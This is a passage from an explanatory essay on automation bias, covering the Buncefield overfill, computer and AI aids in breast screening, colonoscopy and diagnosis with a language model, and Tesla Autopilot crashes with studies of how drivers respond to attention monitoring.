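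The Competent Authority cites two signs that supervisors lacked confidence in the system, although it does not report how many of the eight felt this way. The supervisors brought a small alarm clock into the control room, mainly to track the boundaries between different fuels in the Finaline, and sometimes used it as an extra reminder that a tank was nearly full. One of them also asked for a second independent switch because the gauging system was becoming unreliable.

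The alarm clock was meant as a check independent of the gauge, but operators had to know the flow rate to set it correctly. With 1,400 cubic metres of space left, a tank takes about two and a half hours to fill at 550 cubic metres an hour, but only about an hour and a half at 900. If the flow rose without warning at the start of that period, a clock set for the lower rate would ring about an hour after the tank began to overflow.

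People may therefore rely on a system they don't trust. Skitka's students had also relied on an aid whose accuracy they underestimated, but they had dependable gauges in front of them. The supervisors at Buncefield had no comparable alternative. Someone could measure the level in Tank 912 with a tape through a roof hatch, but this was not a practical way to follow several fillings through a night. The supervisors already distrusted the system, so a warning to be more suspicious of the gauge would have told them nothing new, and they would still have had no other practical way to do their job.

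The judge who sentenced the companies in 2010 spoke of slackness, inefficiency and a more or less complacent approach to safety. That describes the handling of the faults better than it describes the supervisors' opinion of the gauge. The supervisors may also have been complacent in the narrower sense of checking too seldom, since they waited for the alarms of a system that had been failing weekly. But this does not show that they believed the equipment was sound, because people can also check too seldom when they are busy or have nothing to check against.

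### A sticking gauge and a disabled switch

The independent switch should have prevented the overflow whatever the supervisors did. TAV Engineering had designed it with a test lever. Raising the lever simulated a full tank and set off the alarm. After the test, the tester had to return the lever to horizontal and padlock it there. If the lever dropped below horizontal, the switch could not respond to a rising level. The lower position was only for switches that detect a nearly empty tank, so it had no use on Tank 912.

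TAV did not explain that the padlock was essential. Motherwell's staff apparently thought it was there to prevent tampering, and installed the switch without it in July 2004. A tester could therefore raise the lever, hear the alarm and reasonably conclude that the switch worked, but letting go of the lever then left the switch disabled. After the explosion, TAV added a pin that stopped the lever from dropping.

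According to the Competent Authority, the gauge's failures made staff depend more on the switch, but the switch was often inoperable, which made them depend more on the gauge. The gauge failed 14 times in just over three months, a rate of about 50 a year. If staff overlooked one in 50 failures until the tank was full, the switch would have to prevent an overflow about once a year. A switch that works 99 times in 100 would then let through about one overflow a century, while a disabled switch would let through about one a year. Fixing either fault would have greatly reduced the risk of an overflow.

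Nobody was considering the switches and the gauge alarms together. Staff knew by the first week of April 2004 that the previous switch on Tank 912 was not working, yet they kept using the tank for about three months until Motherwell fitted the new one on 1 July. Tank 911, a very busy petrol tank, had operated for at least nine months without a working switch. During these periods, the gauge and its alarms were the only protection, and the supervisors were already using them to run the process.

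### Automatic protection and what it concedes about people

The Investigation Board recommended that similar depots fit an automatic system to prevent overfilling, physically and electrically separate from the gauge. An industry task group had already supported better overfill protection but did not require it to be automatic. The Board wanted it automatic because a second alarm is not fully independent if the person watching the gauge also has to respond to the alarm. An emergency elsewhere on the site could distract that person from the gauge and then from the final alarm, so both would fail for the same reason. The Board considered the chance of this very hard to quantify but probably critical.

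The Process Safety Leadership Group, made up of industry, trade union and regulatory representatives, turned the recommendations into a detailed standard, *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* (2009). Its preferred option for large petrol tanks is automatic protection that is separate from the gauge. An existing site may use another arrangement if automatic shut-off would create more serious risks elsewhere, but it must show that the alternative reduces the risk as effectively. If the alternative includes an operator, the site must also show that the operator will be available and reliable enough to act in time.

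An operator has to notice an alarm, diagnose the problem, plan a response and carry it out before the tank overflows. Under the standard, an analyst must assume that the alarm and the response will fail at least one time in ten, unless a formal assessment supports a better figure. Even with such an assessment, the Leadership Group thought a system that includes an operator was unlikely to exceed the lowest of the four standard grades of reliability, which allows a failure rate of between one in 100 and one in ten. In a simple analysis, an alarm gets no credit as protection if it shares a component with the equipment whose failure it is meant to detect. By that rule, the three alarms on Tank 912 gave no protection against a stuck gauge.

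The time available for a response also depends on how fast the tank is filling. The Leadership Group gives the example of a tank filling at 1,200 cubic metres an hour, which needs 40 cubic metres of space for a two-minute automatic shut-off and another 100 below that for a five-minute response to the "high" alarm. At Buncefield, a five-minute margin calculated for 550 cubic metres an hour would have shrunk to about three minutes at 900. Under the standard, sites should therefore plan for the fastest flow and the slowest response.

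A crew can learn to rely on an automatic shut-off to end a fill, just as it can learn to rely on an alarm. The shut-off would then be the primary control, with no backup. The standard therefore also requires routine filling to stop before the "high" alarm sounds.

A more awkward difficulty with the remedy is that Tank 912 already had, on paper, an automatic switch independent of the gauge. The Competent Authority said that the accident had taught nothing new about preventing major accidents. A protective device may sit unused for years and develop a fault unnoticed, so the Leadership Group requires regular tests of the whole system. Those tests have to show that the device still works after the tester has left, which the test on Tank 912 did not do.

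A similar overfill at the Caribbean Petroleum terminal in Puerto Rico in 2009 suggests that removing alarms doesn't solve the problem either. The CSB, the US agency that investigates chemical accidents, found that the device meant to send tank 409's level to the control room was out of service. Operators had to record the level by hand every hour, which left plenty of time for the tank to overflow between readings, and it had neither an independent high-level alarm nor automatic protection. The petrol formed a vapour cloud covering 107 acres, about four times the area of the one at Buncefield. According to Safety+Health's *CSB issues final report on Caribbean Petroleum explosion, makes recommendations*, the explosion injured three people and damaged about 300 homes. ISHN's *CSB wraps up investigation into 2009 blast at petroleum facility* reports that US rules required only one layer of protection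 against overfilling. The investigators recommended that regulators make automatic protection compulsory.

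## Computer aids in breast screening

The supervisors at Buncefield had no practical way to check their gauge. A radiologist who reads mammograms, which are X-ray images of the breast, can check the computer's advice against the image already on the screen. Breast screening therefore shows whether people keep checking for themselves when they always can. The records are also unusually good, since screening programmes follow hundreds of thousands of women and can count the cancers that their readers missed.

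Sensitivity is the share of women with cancer whose images the reader flags, and specificity is the share of women without cancer whom the reader clears. A recall is a request for a woman to return for more tests. An interval cancer is one diagnosed between screening rounds, after a clear result.

### Reading first, marks second

In June 1998 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the ImageChecker M1000, a computer-aided detection (CAD) system that marks suspicious areas on a mammogram. According to the approval order in the FDA's *Premarket Approval (PMA)* database, the radiologist was to see the marks only after completing the initial reading, as a guard against oversights. In 2002 the FDA approved another product, the MammoReader, in almost the same words.

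AccuDetect is a later product of this kind. According to its entry in the US government's device register, AccessGUDID's *DEVICE*, the radiologist should review each case in the conventional way, then re-examine it with the marks before making a final assessment. The entry adds that the software cannot make a radiologist miss anything "if used properly".

The assurance that the marks cannot lower sensitivity depends on radiologists using them only to add suspicions to their list, and never removing a suspicion because the computer did not mark it. The final list then includes everything the radiologist would have found alone, so sensitivity cannot fall, although specificity can because some of the additions will be harmless. The assurance also assumes that the first reading is as careful as it would have been without the marks. A workstation can hide the marks until the radiologist has finished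 that reading, but it cannot measure how carefully the radiologist looked.

Marks that are visible from the start direct where readers search. Fierce Healthcare's *Computer-aided detection could hinder image interpretation* describes an experiment by Trafton Drew and colleagues, in which readers with CAD concentrated on the marked areas and spent less time searching elsewhere. Readers are then treating unmarked areas as cleared, although the approved procedure does not allow CAD to be used to clear any area.

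Radiologists also used the marks that did appear for more than their intended purpose. According to AccuDetect's entry, marks help only with detection, not with judging what a lesion is. At a 2008 meeting, a radiologist who regularly used CAD rejected the idea that a mark should not make a lesion look more malignant: "That is exactly what CAD is for" (Barnes, 2008). He had a point, since a mark is some evidence of cancer if the system marks cancers more often than healthy tissue. But a single mark is very weak evidence if nearly all marks are false.

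Some newer products are designed to be used while the radiologist reads the images. US rules for CAD devices, reproduced in *M1000 IMAGECHECKER (P970058)* by the software consultancy Innolitics, require the label to describe the intended reading protocol but do not require the radiologist to read first. Innolitics describes MammoScreen 4 as a "concurrent" aid, which shows its marks and suspicion scores while the physician reads. For an earlier version, Innolitics also gives the warning that physicians should not decide a patient's care solely on the software's analysis. Looking at the marks first would have departed from the ImageChecker's approved use, but it is the normal way to use MammoScreen. Concurrent use therefore removes the guarantee that the software can only add to what the radiologist finds.

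### The aid in American practice

American clinics took up CAD once insurers paid more for it. Lehman, Wellman and colleagues (2015), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*, report that radiologists used it for fewer than 5% of US screening mammograms in 2001. Medicare, the federal insurance scheme for older people, raised its payment for CAD in 2002, and by 2008 radiologists used it for 74% of screening mammograms among Medicare patients.

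Early results were disappointing. Seven of a group of 43 facilities introduced the aid between 1998 and 2002. Their recall rate rose from 10.1% to 13.2%, they carried out about a fifth more biopsies, and their specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2%. Their cancer detection rate barely changed, from 4.15 to 4.20 per 1,000 mammograms. Sensitivity rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, but the facilities screened only 156 women with cancer after introducing the aid, so the rise may have been due to chance. The most likely explanation is that radiologists acted on more marks, most of them on healthy tissue.

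When these figures appeared in April 2007, most radiologists who commented disputed them. But the trade magazine Diagnostic Imaging found that some prominent critics of the analysis were also worried about misuse of CAD. It quoted the comment, "Nobody knows how widespread misuse is." The figures could not show how common misuse was, because they recorded which facilities had CAD, not whether a radiologist had read the image before looking at the marks.

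Lehman and colleagues then examined digital mammograms from 2003 to 2009, about 496,000 read with CAD and 130,000 without. Sensitivity was 85.3% with CAD and 87.3% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Specificity was almost the same, and readers found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 mammograms either way. CAD no longer led to the extra false alarms seen in earlier years, but it still showed no benefit.

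The result was more worrying for the 107 of the 271 radiologists who had read some mammograms with CAD and some without. Their sensitivity was 83.3% with CAD and 89.6% without it. Their odds of catching a cancer were about half as high with CAD (95% confidence interval for the odds ratio, 0.29 to 0.97). This is consistent with readers treating unmarked images as healthy. Lehman and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which readers were less likely to flag visible lesions that CAD had left unmarked.

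Lehman and colleagues advise caution about this subgroup, and a rough calculation supports them. The 107 radiologists read only 45,990 mammograms without CAD. If cancer was as common in these as in the whole study, about 230 of the women had it. At a sensitivity of 89.6%, the radiologists missed about 24 of these cancers, and at 83.3% they would have missed about 39. The finding therefore depends on a difference of about 15 missed cancers. The radiologists also tended to use CAD at some workplaces and not at others, so differences between the workplaces could account for part of the gap.

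The many false marks help explain why the aid did so little good. On the most optimistic view that Lehman and colleagues consider, CAD would find one extra cancer per 1,000 women and put 2,000 to 4,000 false marks on their images. The radiologist would have to act on the mark for that cancer and dismiss the thousands of others. Diagnostic Imaging's *Imagers prove too hasty in dismissing breast CAD* reports a University of Chicago study in which radiologists saw the computer's correct marks but dismissed 70% of them as benign.

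Different readers can thus rely too much or too little on the same device. Stamatia Destounis, a breast radiologist quoted in AuntMinnie's *Ignoring breast CAD detections cuts sensitivity*, thought that novices believe the marks "and run with them", while experts have made up their minds before they switch CAD on. The experts she describes follow the approved order, which leaves them reluctant to change their minds. There were signs of the same difficulty in the Army experiments with photographs of camouflaged soldiers.

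### Experiments with planted errors

Screening records rarely show what a radiologist would have decided with different advice. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) controlled the advice in *Automation bias in mammography*. According to *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and assigned each a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious an image looks. They saw suggested categories that they believed came from a new AI product, but the experimenters had written them. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

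| Readers | Correct category when the suggestion was right | Correct category when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups performed almost equally when the advice was correct, so their differences in skill showed only when it was wrong. A hospital that compared its junior and senior readers during routine work with a good AI system might conclude that experience no longer mattered much.

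However, the drop of 37 to 60 percentage points overstates the harm. It compares wrong advice with right advice, and nobody read the images without advice, so part of the drop reflects the help readers got from correct suggestions. A wrong BI-RADS category may also be only one step off on the scale, which is not the same as a missed cancer. The supposed product made 12 errors in 40 cases, much worse than anything in clinical use, and the readers knew that no patient depended on them. The experiment shows that wrong advice can mislead even very experienced radiologists, but not how often it does so at work.

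Experience made a bigger difference in a smaller experiment on brain scans. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery, with and without AI. Of the scans on which the AI marked a harmless feature, inexperienced readers called 63% normal without the AI and 23% with it. For moderately experienced readers, the figure fell from 60% to 47%. Very experienced readers called 63% normal either way. Each percentage comes from only 30 ratings, so the contrast with Dratsch's experts may not mean much. It may also be easier to reject a mark on a particular vessel than a verdict on a whole breast.

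Those two experiments tested errors of commission, whereas Taib and colleagues (2026) used an eye tracker to study errors of omission. Ten readers from England's National Health Service (NHS) read 60 screening examinations with and without AI prompts. Sánchez reports that their median sensitivity on the cancers the AI missed was 71% unaided and 39% with the AI. The readers could see the images equally well in both conditions. Their gaze changed only when the prompts were wrong, which suggests that the AI affected where they looked as well as what they concluded. The study had only ten readers, and its test set contained far more AI errors than they would meet in a normal clinic, but it provides the most direct evidence of what a missing prompt does.

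People seem to be poor judges of whether automated advice is misleading them. *Automation complacency* (Janhonen, Saadeh and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised crossover study in which AI improved clinicians' overall accuracy, but nearly half of the errors they made with it were linked to misleading advice. In interviews, all of them denied that the AI had misled them. The airline pilots in Mosier and Skitka's simulator study had given equally unreliable accounts.

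Human advice can have the same effect. Sánchez cites an experiment in which physicians received the same false advice, labelled for some as coming from an AI and for others as coming from a human expert. The advice lowered accuracy by a similar amount in both groups. Replacing the AI with a colleague would therefore not remove the problem, unless the colleague makes a separate reading first. Many European screening programmes require two radiologists to read every mammogram independently.

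### What current AI does in screening programmes

Current systems learn from large collections of images and are much better than the CAD of the 2000s. The strongest evidence comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned women to AI-supported reading or to standard reading by two radiologists. PRAIM, a much larger German study published as *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, followed AI in routine use. The radiologists chose whether to use the AI, so the comparison was not randomized.

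| | MASAI | PRAIM |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 105,934 | 463,094 |
| Cancers found per 1,000, with AI | 6.4 | 6.7 |
| Cancers found per 1,000, without AI | 5.0 | 5.7 |
| Recalls per 1,000, with AI | 22 | 37.4 |
| Recalls per 1,000, without AI | 20 | 38.3 |

The MASAI recall rates come from an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women. The false-positive rate in that analysis was 1.5% in both groups. In PRAIM, 17.9% of the women recalled with AI had cancer, compared with 14.9% of those recalled without it. Unlike the facilities that bought CAD around 2000, both programmes found more cancers without recalling many more healthy women.

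PRAIM's software labelled some examinations as normal and raised an alert when a radiologist had cleared an image that it rated as highly suspicious. The alert follows the 1998 logic, because it comes after the radiologist's own decision and can only add a suspicion. The "normal" label comes before the reading and could make it less thorough. PRAIM's gain is also less certain than MASAI's, because radiologists chose when to use the AI and may have used it on different kinds of cases from those they read without it.

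Finding more cancers helps only if some of them would otherwise have done harm. MASAI therefore also counted interval cancers, and Sánchez gives the rates as 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. These rates show that AI-supported reading was not appreciably worse, but the lower rate with AI may be due to chance. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

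Per 100,000 women, AI-supported reading found about 140 more cancers at screening, while about 21 fewer appeared before the next round. The other 120 or so may be cancers that the next screening would have caught, which would mean the women were diagnosed earlier, but some might never have caused any trouble. An expert panel's position paper, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, favors the explanation of earlier diagnosis because most of the additional cancers were small, invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. That is encouraging, but MASAI did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

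Newer research in Britain has found similar results. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested a Google system on 115,973 past mammograms from the NHS. For all cancers that appeared within 39 months, the AI's sensitivity was 54.1%, compared with 43.7% for the first human reader, but its specificity was slightly lower. It detected a quarter of the interval cancers. When a simulation replaced the second reader with the AI, reading time fell by 32% and detection rose by 17.7%. This kind of simulation cannot account for changes in how the remaining reader behaves.

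### Letting AI decide how many people read an image

Double reading takes a great deal of specialists' time. According to *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*, several countries struggle to sustain it because they lack experienced breast radiologists. An early attempt to use one reader instead of two relied on the old CAD. *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008) reports a trial with 31,057 women that compared one reader plus CAD with two readers. Madden Yee (2008) reported that the results matched.

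MASAI used AI to sort the examinations, scoring each from 1 to 10. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, one radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The AI also gave the radiologists decision support while they read.

This arrangement reduced the reading workload by 44.2%. If *p* is the share of images that get two readers, the average number of readings per image is 1 + *p* instead of 2, a saving of (1 − *p*)/2. This implies that *p* is about 12%, so because of the AI's score, roughly 88% of the women had one reader instead of two.

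Such a rule does turn advice into control, but it differs from the reliance that Lehman and colleagues suspected, in which radiologists stop looking at unmarked areas. The Swedish researchers wrote the rule down, tested the whole arrangement against two readers and followed the women to see which cancers it had missed. Anyone can look up which score sends an image to one reader, and a programme can change the threshold if too many cancers are missed. Radiologists who stop looking at unmarked areas are not following a threshold that a programme could change. Janhonen and colleagues call this decision substitution "masquerading as" decision support, and blame much of it on pressure to be productive.

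Even when a programme openly delegates part of the reading to AI, the one remaining radiologist may still rely on it in unplanned ways. Under the MASAI rule, a radiologist who reads an image alone knows that the AI gave it a low score. Cancers will also be very rare among these images. In data from Norway's screening programme, the software version used in MASAI gave its top score to 87.1% of screen-detected cancers, and a newer version gave it to 93.5%. If a programme finds 5 cancers per 1,000 women and these percentages hold, a radiologist reading the low-scored images would meet a detectable cancer about once in 1,400 examinations with the older version and once in 2,700 with the newer one, compared with once in 200 without the sorting.

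So the remaining reader's job gets harder as the software improves. Bainbridge's objection to asking people to watch for rare abnormalities applies here. But the remaining reader still has something to find. Both versions gave the top score to only about 45% of interval cancers, so more than half of these would have had just one reader under the MASAI rule, though some would have been invisible to anybody at the time.

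MASAI's good results already reflect the effects of any over-reliance during the trial, which is a strong point in its favour. But they can't show whether readers will look less carefully after five years of seeing low-scored images that nearly always turn out to be normal.

*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists still read every examination without seeing the AI's result, and the AI acted as a third reader. If its score passed a set limit, the case went to a consensus meeting even when neither radiologist had picked it out. Because nobody sees the AI's flags until the readings are over, a missing flag cannot discourage a radiologist from picking out a case. However, this design saves no first or second readings, and the shortage of radiologists was a major reason for bringing in AI.

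### Colonoscopy and diagnosis with a language model

A radiologist who stops searching unmarked areas might start again if the software were switched off, or might have lost the habit. The only direct evidence that Sánchez found on this comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Software that marks suspected growths on the video helps while it is running. It raised the share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8% in one randomised trial and from 20.3% to 29.1% in another.

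Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres performed unaided in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced the software. The doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients before (28.4%) and in 145 of 648 afterwards (22.4%). The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

Three months is a short time to lose a skill. The doctors may have come to expect the marks and scanned the video less actively, a habit they could reverse once they noticed it. Or the patients may have differed. The study compared results before and after without random assignment, so seasonal changes or a shift in who received an unaided examination could produce a similar drop. The finding justifies measuring unaided performance elsewhere, but it does not yet prove that AI erodes it.

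Even if the software caused the whole drop, it could still be worth using. Suppose that a clinic gains 9 to 14 percentage points in examinations with the software and loses 6 in those without it. The clinic still gains overall if it uses the software in more than about 30% to 40% of examinations. Patients are worse off when their doctor works without the software, because it has broken down or the doctor has moved to a clinic that does not have it. A loss of unaided skill would also make the trials overstate the software's benefit if the doctors who examined the unaided patients were already used to working with it.

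A clinician using a language model has to assess an argument rather than a mark on an image. Goh and colleagues (2024) gave 50 physicians difficult written cases. Physicians with access to GPT-4 scored a median of 76% for their reasoning, compared with 74% for those with only conventional resources. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, so the physicians gained almost nothing from advice that was better than their own judgement. The trial did not establish why, and since then models have changed and people have become more familiar with such tools.

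Qazi and colleagues (2026) tested the opposite failure by randomly assigning 44 physicians to see either ordinary language-model suggestions or suggestions with serious errors planted in three of six cases. Consulting the model was optional, and all the physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who received the planted errors still reasoned less accurately. The trial shows that this much training is not sufficient protection, but it can't show whether untrained physicians would have done worse, because it included none.

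Sánchez suggests that the difference arises because a radiologist can inspect a marked spot in moments, whereas checking a proposed diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. That could explain the results of both language-model trials, because a physician who can't easily tell good advice from bad will reject some of the good and accept some of the bad. But neither trial tested this explanation, and the wrong BI-RADS suggestions misled radiologists even though they had the whole image in front of them.

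### Better averages and weaker checks

As in the earlier example of missed faults, an aid can improve the overall outcome even while people check less. The eye-tracking results give a rough idea of the size of these effects in screening. Suppose that readers find 71% of all cancers unaided and, with AI, 90% of the cancers it marks. Of the cancers it does not mark, they find 71% if they keep searching as before and 39% if they behave like Taib's readers.

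| Cancers found per 1,000 | AI marks 85% of cancers | AI marks 50% of cancers |
|---|---|---|
| Readers without AI | 710 | 710 |
| Readers with AI who search less elsewhere | 824 | 645 |
| Readers with AI who search as before | 872 | 805 |

When the AI works well, the programme finds 114 more cancers than it would without it, even though readers search less carefully and miss 48 cancers as a result. Giving up the AI to protect their vigilance would then be a mistake. But if the AI marks fewer than about 63% of cancers, the same readers do worse than they would with no AI. These figures are only an illustration, since the 39% comes from ten readers and an artificial set of cases.

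An AI system's performance shifts between sites. When Google's system ran on live cases at 12 NHS sites, without influencing any decisions, the images differed so much from the earlier images that the researchers had to recalibrate its threshold. They noticed because they were checking for such a shift before anyone relied on the system. In routine use, the earliest sign would be radiologists repeatedly finding cancers that the AI had scored as low, which they can do only if they still search those images properly. Otherwise, a programme has to wait for interval cancers, which can take two or three years to be diagnosed.

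## Driver assistance used as self-driving

Many cars now steer, brake and accelerate for long stretches while the driver supervises. A driver who has to correct the steering may have only a few seconds to notice the problem, whereas a radiologist can go back to an image before deciding. SAE International, the engineering body whose 0-to-5 scale the industry uses, calls this Level 2, or partial driving automation. The scale is separate from Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels, on which a Level 2 car would be at about 7 because it acts without first getting the driver's approval.

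Such a car therefore assists under supervision rather than giving advice. The same shift occurs because the driver, like someone who receives automated advice, is responsible for checking a system that is nearly always right, and skipping a check usually has no consequences.

At Level 2 the driver must watch the road, know the system's limits and be ready to take over at any moment. At Level 3 the system monitors the road within stated conditions, and the driver may do something else until it signals them to take over. A Level 3 system therefore has to detect when it can't handle a situation. A Level 2 system may steer towards a barrier without alerting the driver, so the absence of an alert doesn't show that the road is clear.

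A driving system's operational design domain is the set of roads, speeds and weather it is meant for. The design envelope includes more conditions, and at Level 2 one of them is an attentive driver.

### Williston, 2016

Tesla's Autopilot combines Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane, with cruise control that keeps its distance from the vehicle ahead. On 7 May 2016 a man was using both in a Model S near Williston, Florida, when an oncoming truck turned left across his path. The car hit the trailer at 74 miles an hour and passed underneath, which sheared off the car's roof and killed him. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents and makes recommendations but cannot enforce them, examined the crash in *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017).

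According to the owner's manual, Autosteer was only for highways and limited-access roads, which traffic enters and leaves by ramps. It required a fully attentive driver with both hands on the wheel. The road at Williston was a divided highway, but it had side roads and crossing traffic, and neither Autopilot nor the car's emergency braking could reliably detect crossing vehicles. Drivers could still switch Autopilot on wherever it detected lane markings.

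Tesla already had the map data to prevent this, but it used the type of road to decide how fast Autopilot could go, not whether it could operate. The software classed the Williston road as "preferred" and allowed up to 90 miles an hour there, although the limit was 65. On the undivided road earlier in the trip, it allowed only 5 miles an hour above the limit.

Autopilot was on for 37 of the trip's 41 minutes and detected the driver's hands on the wheel for 25 seconds, about 1% of that time. One hands-off period lasted nearly six minutes. Seven times, the car displayed a message telling the driver to hold the wheel, and six of those times it then sounded a chime. It never reached the second, louder chime. Touching the wheel restarted the warning sequence, so the driver could keep the warnings from escalating while hardly steering.

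The Tesla driver's last action was to raise the cruising speed, 1 minute 51 seconds before the crash. The NTSB calculated that both drivers had about ten seconds to act. It found that the probable cause was the truck driver's failure to give way, combined with the car driver's inattention due to over-reliance on Autopilot. Autopilot's design contributed to that over-reliance. No camera recorded where he was looking, so the NTSB based its finding of inattention on the long periods when his hands were off the wheel and the lack of any braking or steering. In Claims Journal's *NTSB Says Tesla Automation Contributed to 2016 Fatal Florida Crash* (2017), the Board's chairman said that the system had "worked as designed" but had given the driver "far too much leeway".

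The Board asked Tesla and five other carmakers to confine their systems to the conditions they were designed for and to find better ways to sense whether the driver was engaged. Tesla shortened the time before the first warning and made Autosteer unavailable after three warnings, for an hour or until the next restart. Drivers could still use Autosteer on any road with adequate lane markings.

### Mountain View, 2018

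On 23 March 2018, Autopilot steered a Tesla Model X out of its lane as the car approached a left-hand exit on a motorway in Mountain View, California. The car entered the paved wedge between the exit and the main road, sped up from about 63 to 71 miles an hour and hit the end of a concrete barrier, killing the driver. An earlier crash had crushed the cushion in front of the barrier, and the NTSB concluded that the driver would most likely have survived if the authorities had repaired it in time.

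A strategy game was open on his phone, and the phone's logs showed that he had also used it on each of the four previous mornings while driving to work with Autopilot on. The logs could not show whether he was holding the phone when he crashed. The car detected no force on the wheel for 43% of the last minute, including the last six seconds. The car gave no warning in the last 15 minutes because its software allowed up to three minutes without hands on the wheel in those conditions.

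He knew that Autopilot could fail at this spot. His family and a friend told investigators that it had steered him towards the gore many times, and the car's data showed two probable instances in the previous month. Both times his hands were on the wheel, and he corrected the steering within two seconds. The game had also been in use on one of those mornings. He may therefore have been watching the stretch he distrusted and relying on Autopilot for the rest. That plan sounds reasonable, but it fails if the driver loses track of where the car is even once.

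Knowing about a fault does not protect a driver who isn't watching the road when it recurs. The supervisors at Buncefield also relied on equipment they knew to be faulty, but they had little else to go on, whereas this driver needed only to look up.

Limiting Autopilot to motorways would not have prevented the Mountain View crash, which happened on a motorway, though one with faded lane markings. It might have prevented a crash at Delray Beach, Florida, in March 2019, when a Model 3 on Autopilot drove into a crossing truck, much as the car at Williston had. The highway at Delray Beach was not a motorway, and the NTSB counted more than 34 side roads and private driveways along about five miles of it.

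Tesla told the Board that limits on the operational design domain do not apply to a Level 2 system, because the driver decides where to use it. It said that Autopilot was safe on undivided roads too, as long as the driver stayed attentive and ready to take control. This defence is coherent, since drivers also decide where to use ordinary cruise control, and Tesla gave them more than 50 warnings in the manual and a reminder each time they switched Autopilot on. But it relies on drivers staying vigilant for long periods, which Bainbridge thought people could not do. The Board concluded that Tesla had created a system "designed to fail", because the misuse was foreseeable.

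The Board also criticised the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator that can seek recalls. NHTSA had no plans to check whether carmakers confined Level 2 systems to suitable roads, and said it would act if it found a pattern of safety defects. The Board called this misguided because it meant waiting for problems to occur. It recommended setting performance standards for driver monitoring, then requiring all new cars with Level 2 systems to meet them.

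### Measuring attention through the wheel or the eyes

A torque sensor measures the turning force on the steering wheel. It can miss a hand that rests too lightly, and it can't distinguish a driver who is watching the road from one who has one hand on the wheel and a phone in the other. Some cars instead use touch sensors, which detect a light hand but not where the driver is looking.

A camera aimed at the driver comes closer to measuring attention. Cadillac's 2018 Super Cruise used infrared light to track the driver's head. Head tracking can miss a driver who lowers only their eyes, so some systems also track gaze. But *Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024) points out that no system on the market can determine what a driver is thinking. A driver may look straight at a stopped truck while thinking about something else, or may see it and wait for the car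 to brake.

The timing of alerts matters too. European rules, as described in the NTSB's Mountain View report, require a visual warning after at most 15 seconds without hands on the wheel and an audible one after 30. Tesla said that its cars in Europe complied, so its longer American intervals were a choice, not a technical limit. NHTSA found that drivers usually have less than three seconds to react before a crash. Even a 15-second hands-off timer will therefore rarely catch the particular lapse that leads to a crash, though it can encourage a habit of attention.

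### How drivers changed over a month

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, has worked with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to film ordinary drivers as they get used to these systems. *Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024) studied 29 people who each spent four weeks driving a 2017 Volvo S90 with Pilot Assist, a Level 2 system. Analysts watched the video from limited-access roads and recorded when the driver was eating, grooming, handling a phone or doing something else that took hands and eyes away from driving.

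Volvo updated the software twice during the study, so the researchers divided the drivers into three groups. Group A drove before the updates, group B between them and group C after both.

| Group and fortnight | Time distracted, driving manually | Time distracted, with Pilot Assist | Hours of Pilot Assist |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (10 drivers), first | 12.1% | 5.7% | 1.6 |
| A, second | 16.8% | 18.8% | 1.0 |
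| B (10 drivers), first | 12.8% | 7.4% | 2.4 |
| B, second | 9.6% | 24.7% | 0.6 |
| C (9 drivers), first | 15.2% | 31.8% | 18.0 |
| C, second | 18.7% | 33.7% | 7.9 |

In the first two weeks, the drivers in groups A and B were less distracted with Pilot Assist than without it. They seem to have been cautious with the system at first, but their distraction while using it more than tripled in the next two weeks. The summary in IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) omits the early result and states that all three groups were distracted more often with Pilot Assist. Because of this early caution, a carmaker that tested new users for a few days might conclude that its system made drivers more attentive.

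However, the amounts of driving were very small. Group B used Pilot Assist for only 0.6 hours in the second fortnight, so its 24.7% represents about nine minutes of distraction among ten people. Group A's increase could be due to chance. Group C provides far more data, but its drivers spent more time on motorways and their training emphasised the system's benefits, so the software updates may not explain why they were distracted from the start. Drivers also chose when to switch Pilot Assist on, and some may have done so because they wanted to eat or use the phone, in which case the system made the distraction easier but was not its original cause.

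A reply in Malay Mail (2024) defended Pilot Assist but accepted that drivers may pay less visual attention while using it, and attributed this to their feeling safe. That feeling is a risk because a Level 2 car can't be relied on to handle whatever the driver fails to see.

Mueller and colleagues studied how people respond to attention warnings. Fourteen drivers who had never used partial automation each had a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month. Together they drove a little over 12,000 miles on Autopilot and received 3,858 warnings, about one every three miles. For about half of the warnings, the driver had at least one hand on the wheel but wasn't turning it enough for the sensor to detect. A driver who receives many such warnings learns that nudging the wheel stops them, whether or not anyone is watching the road.

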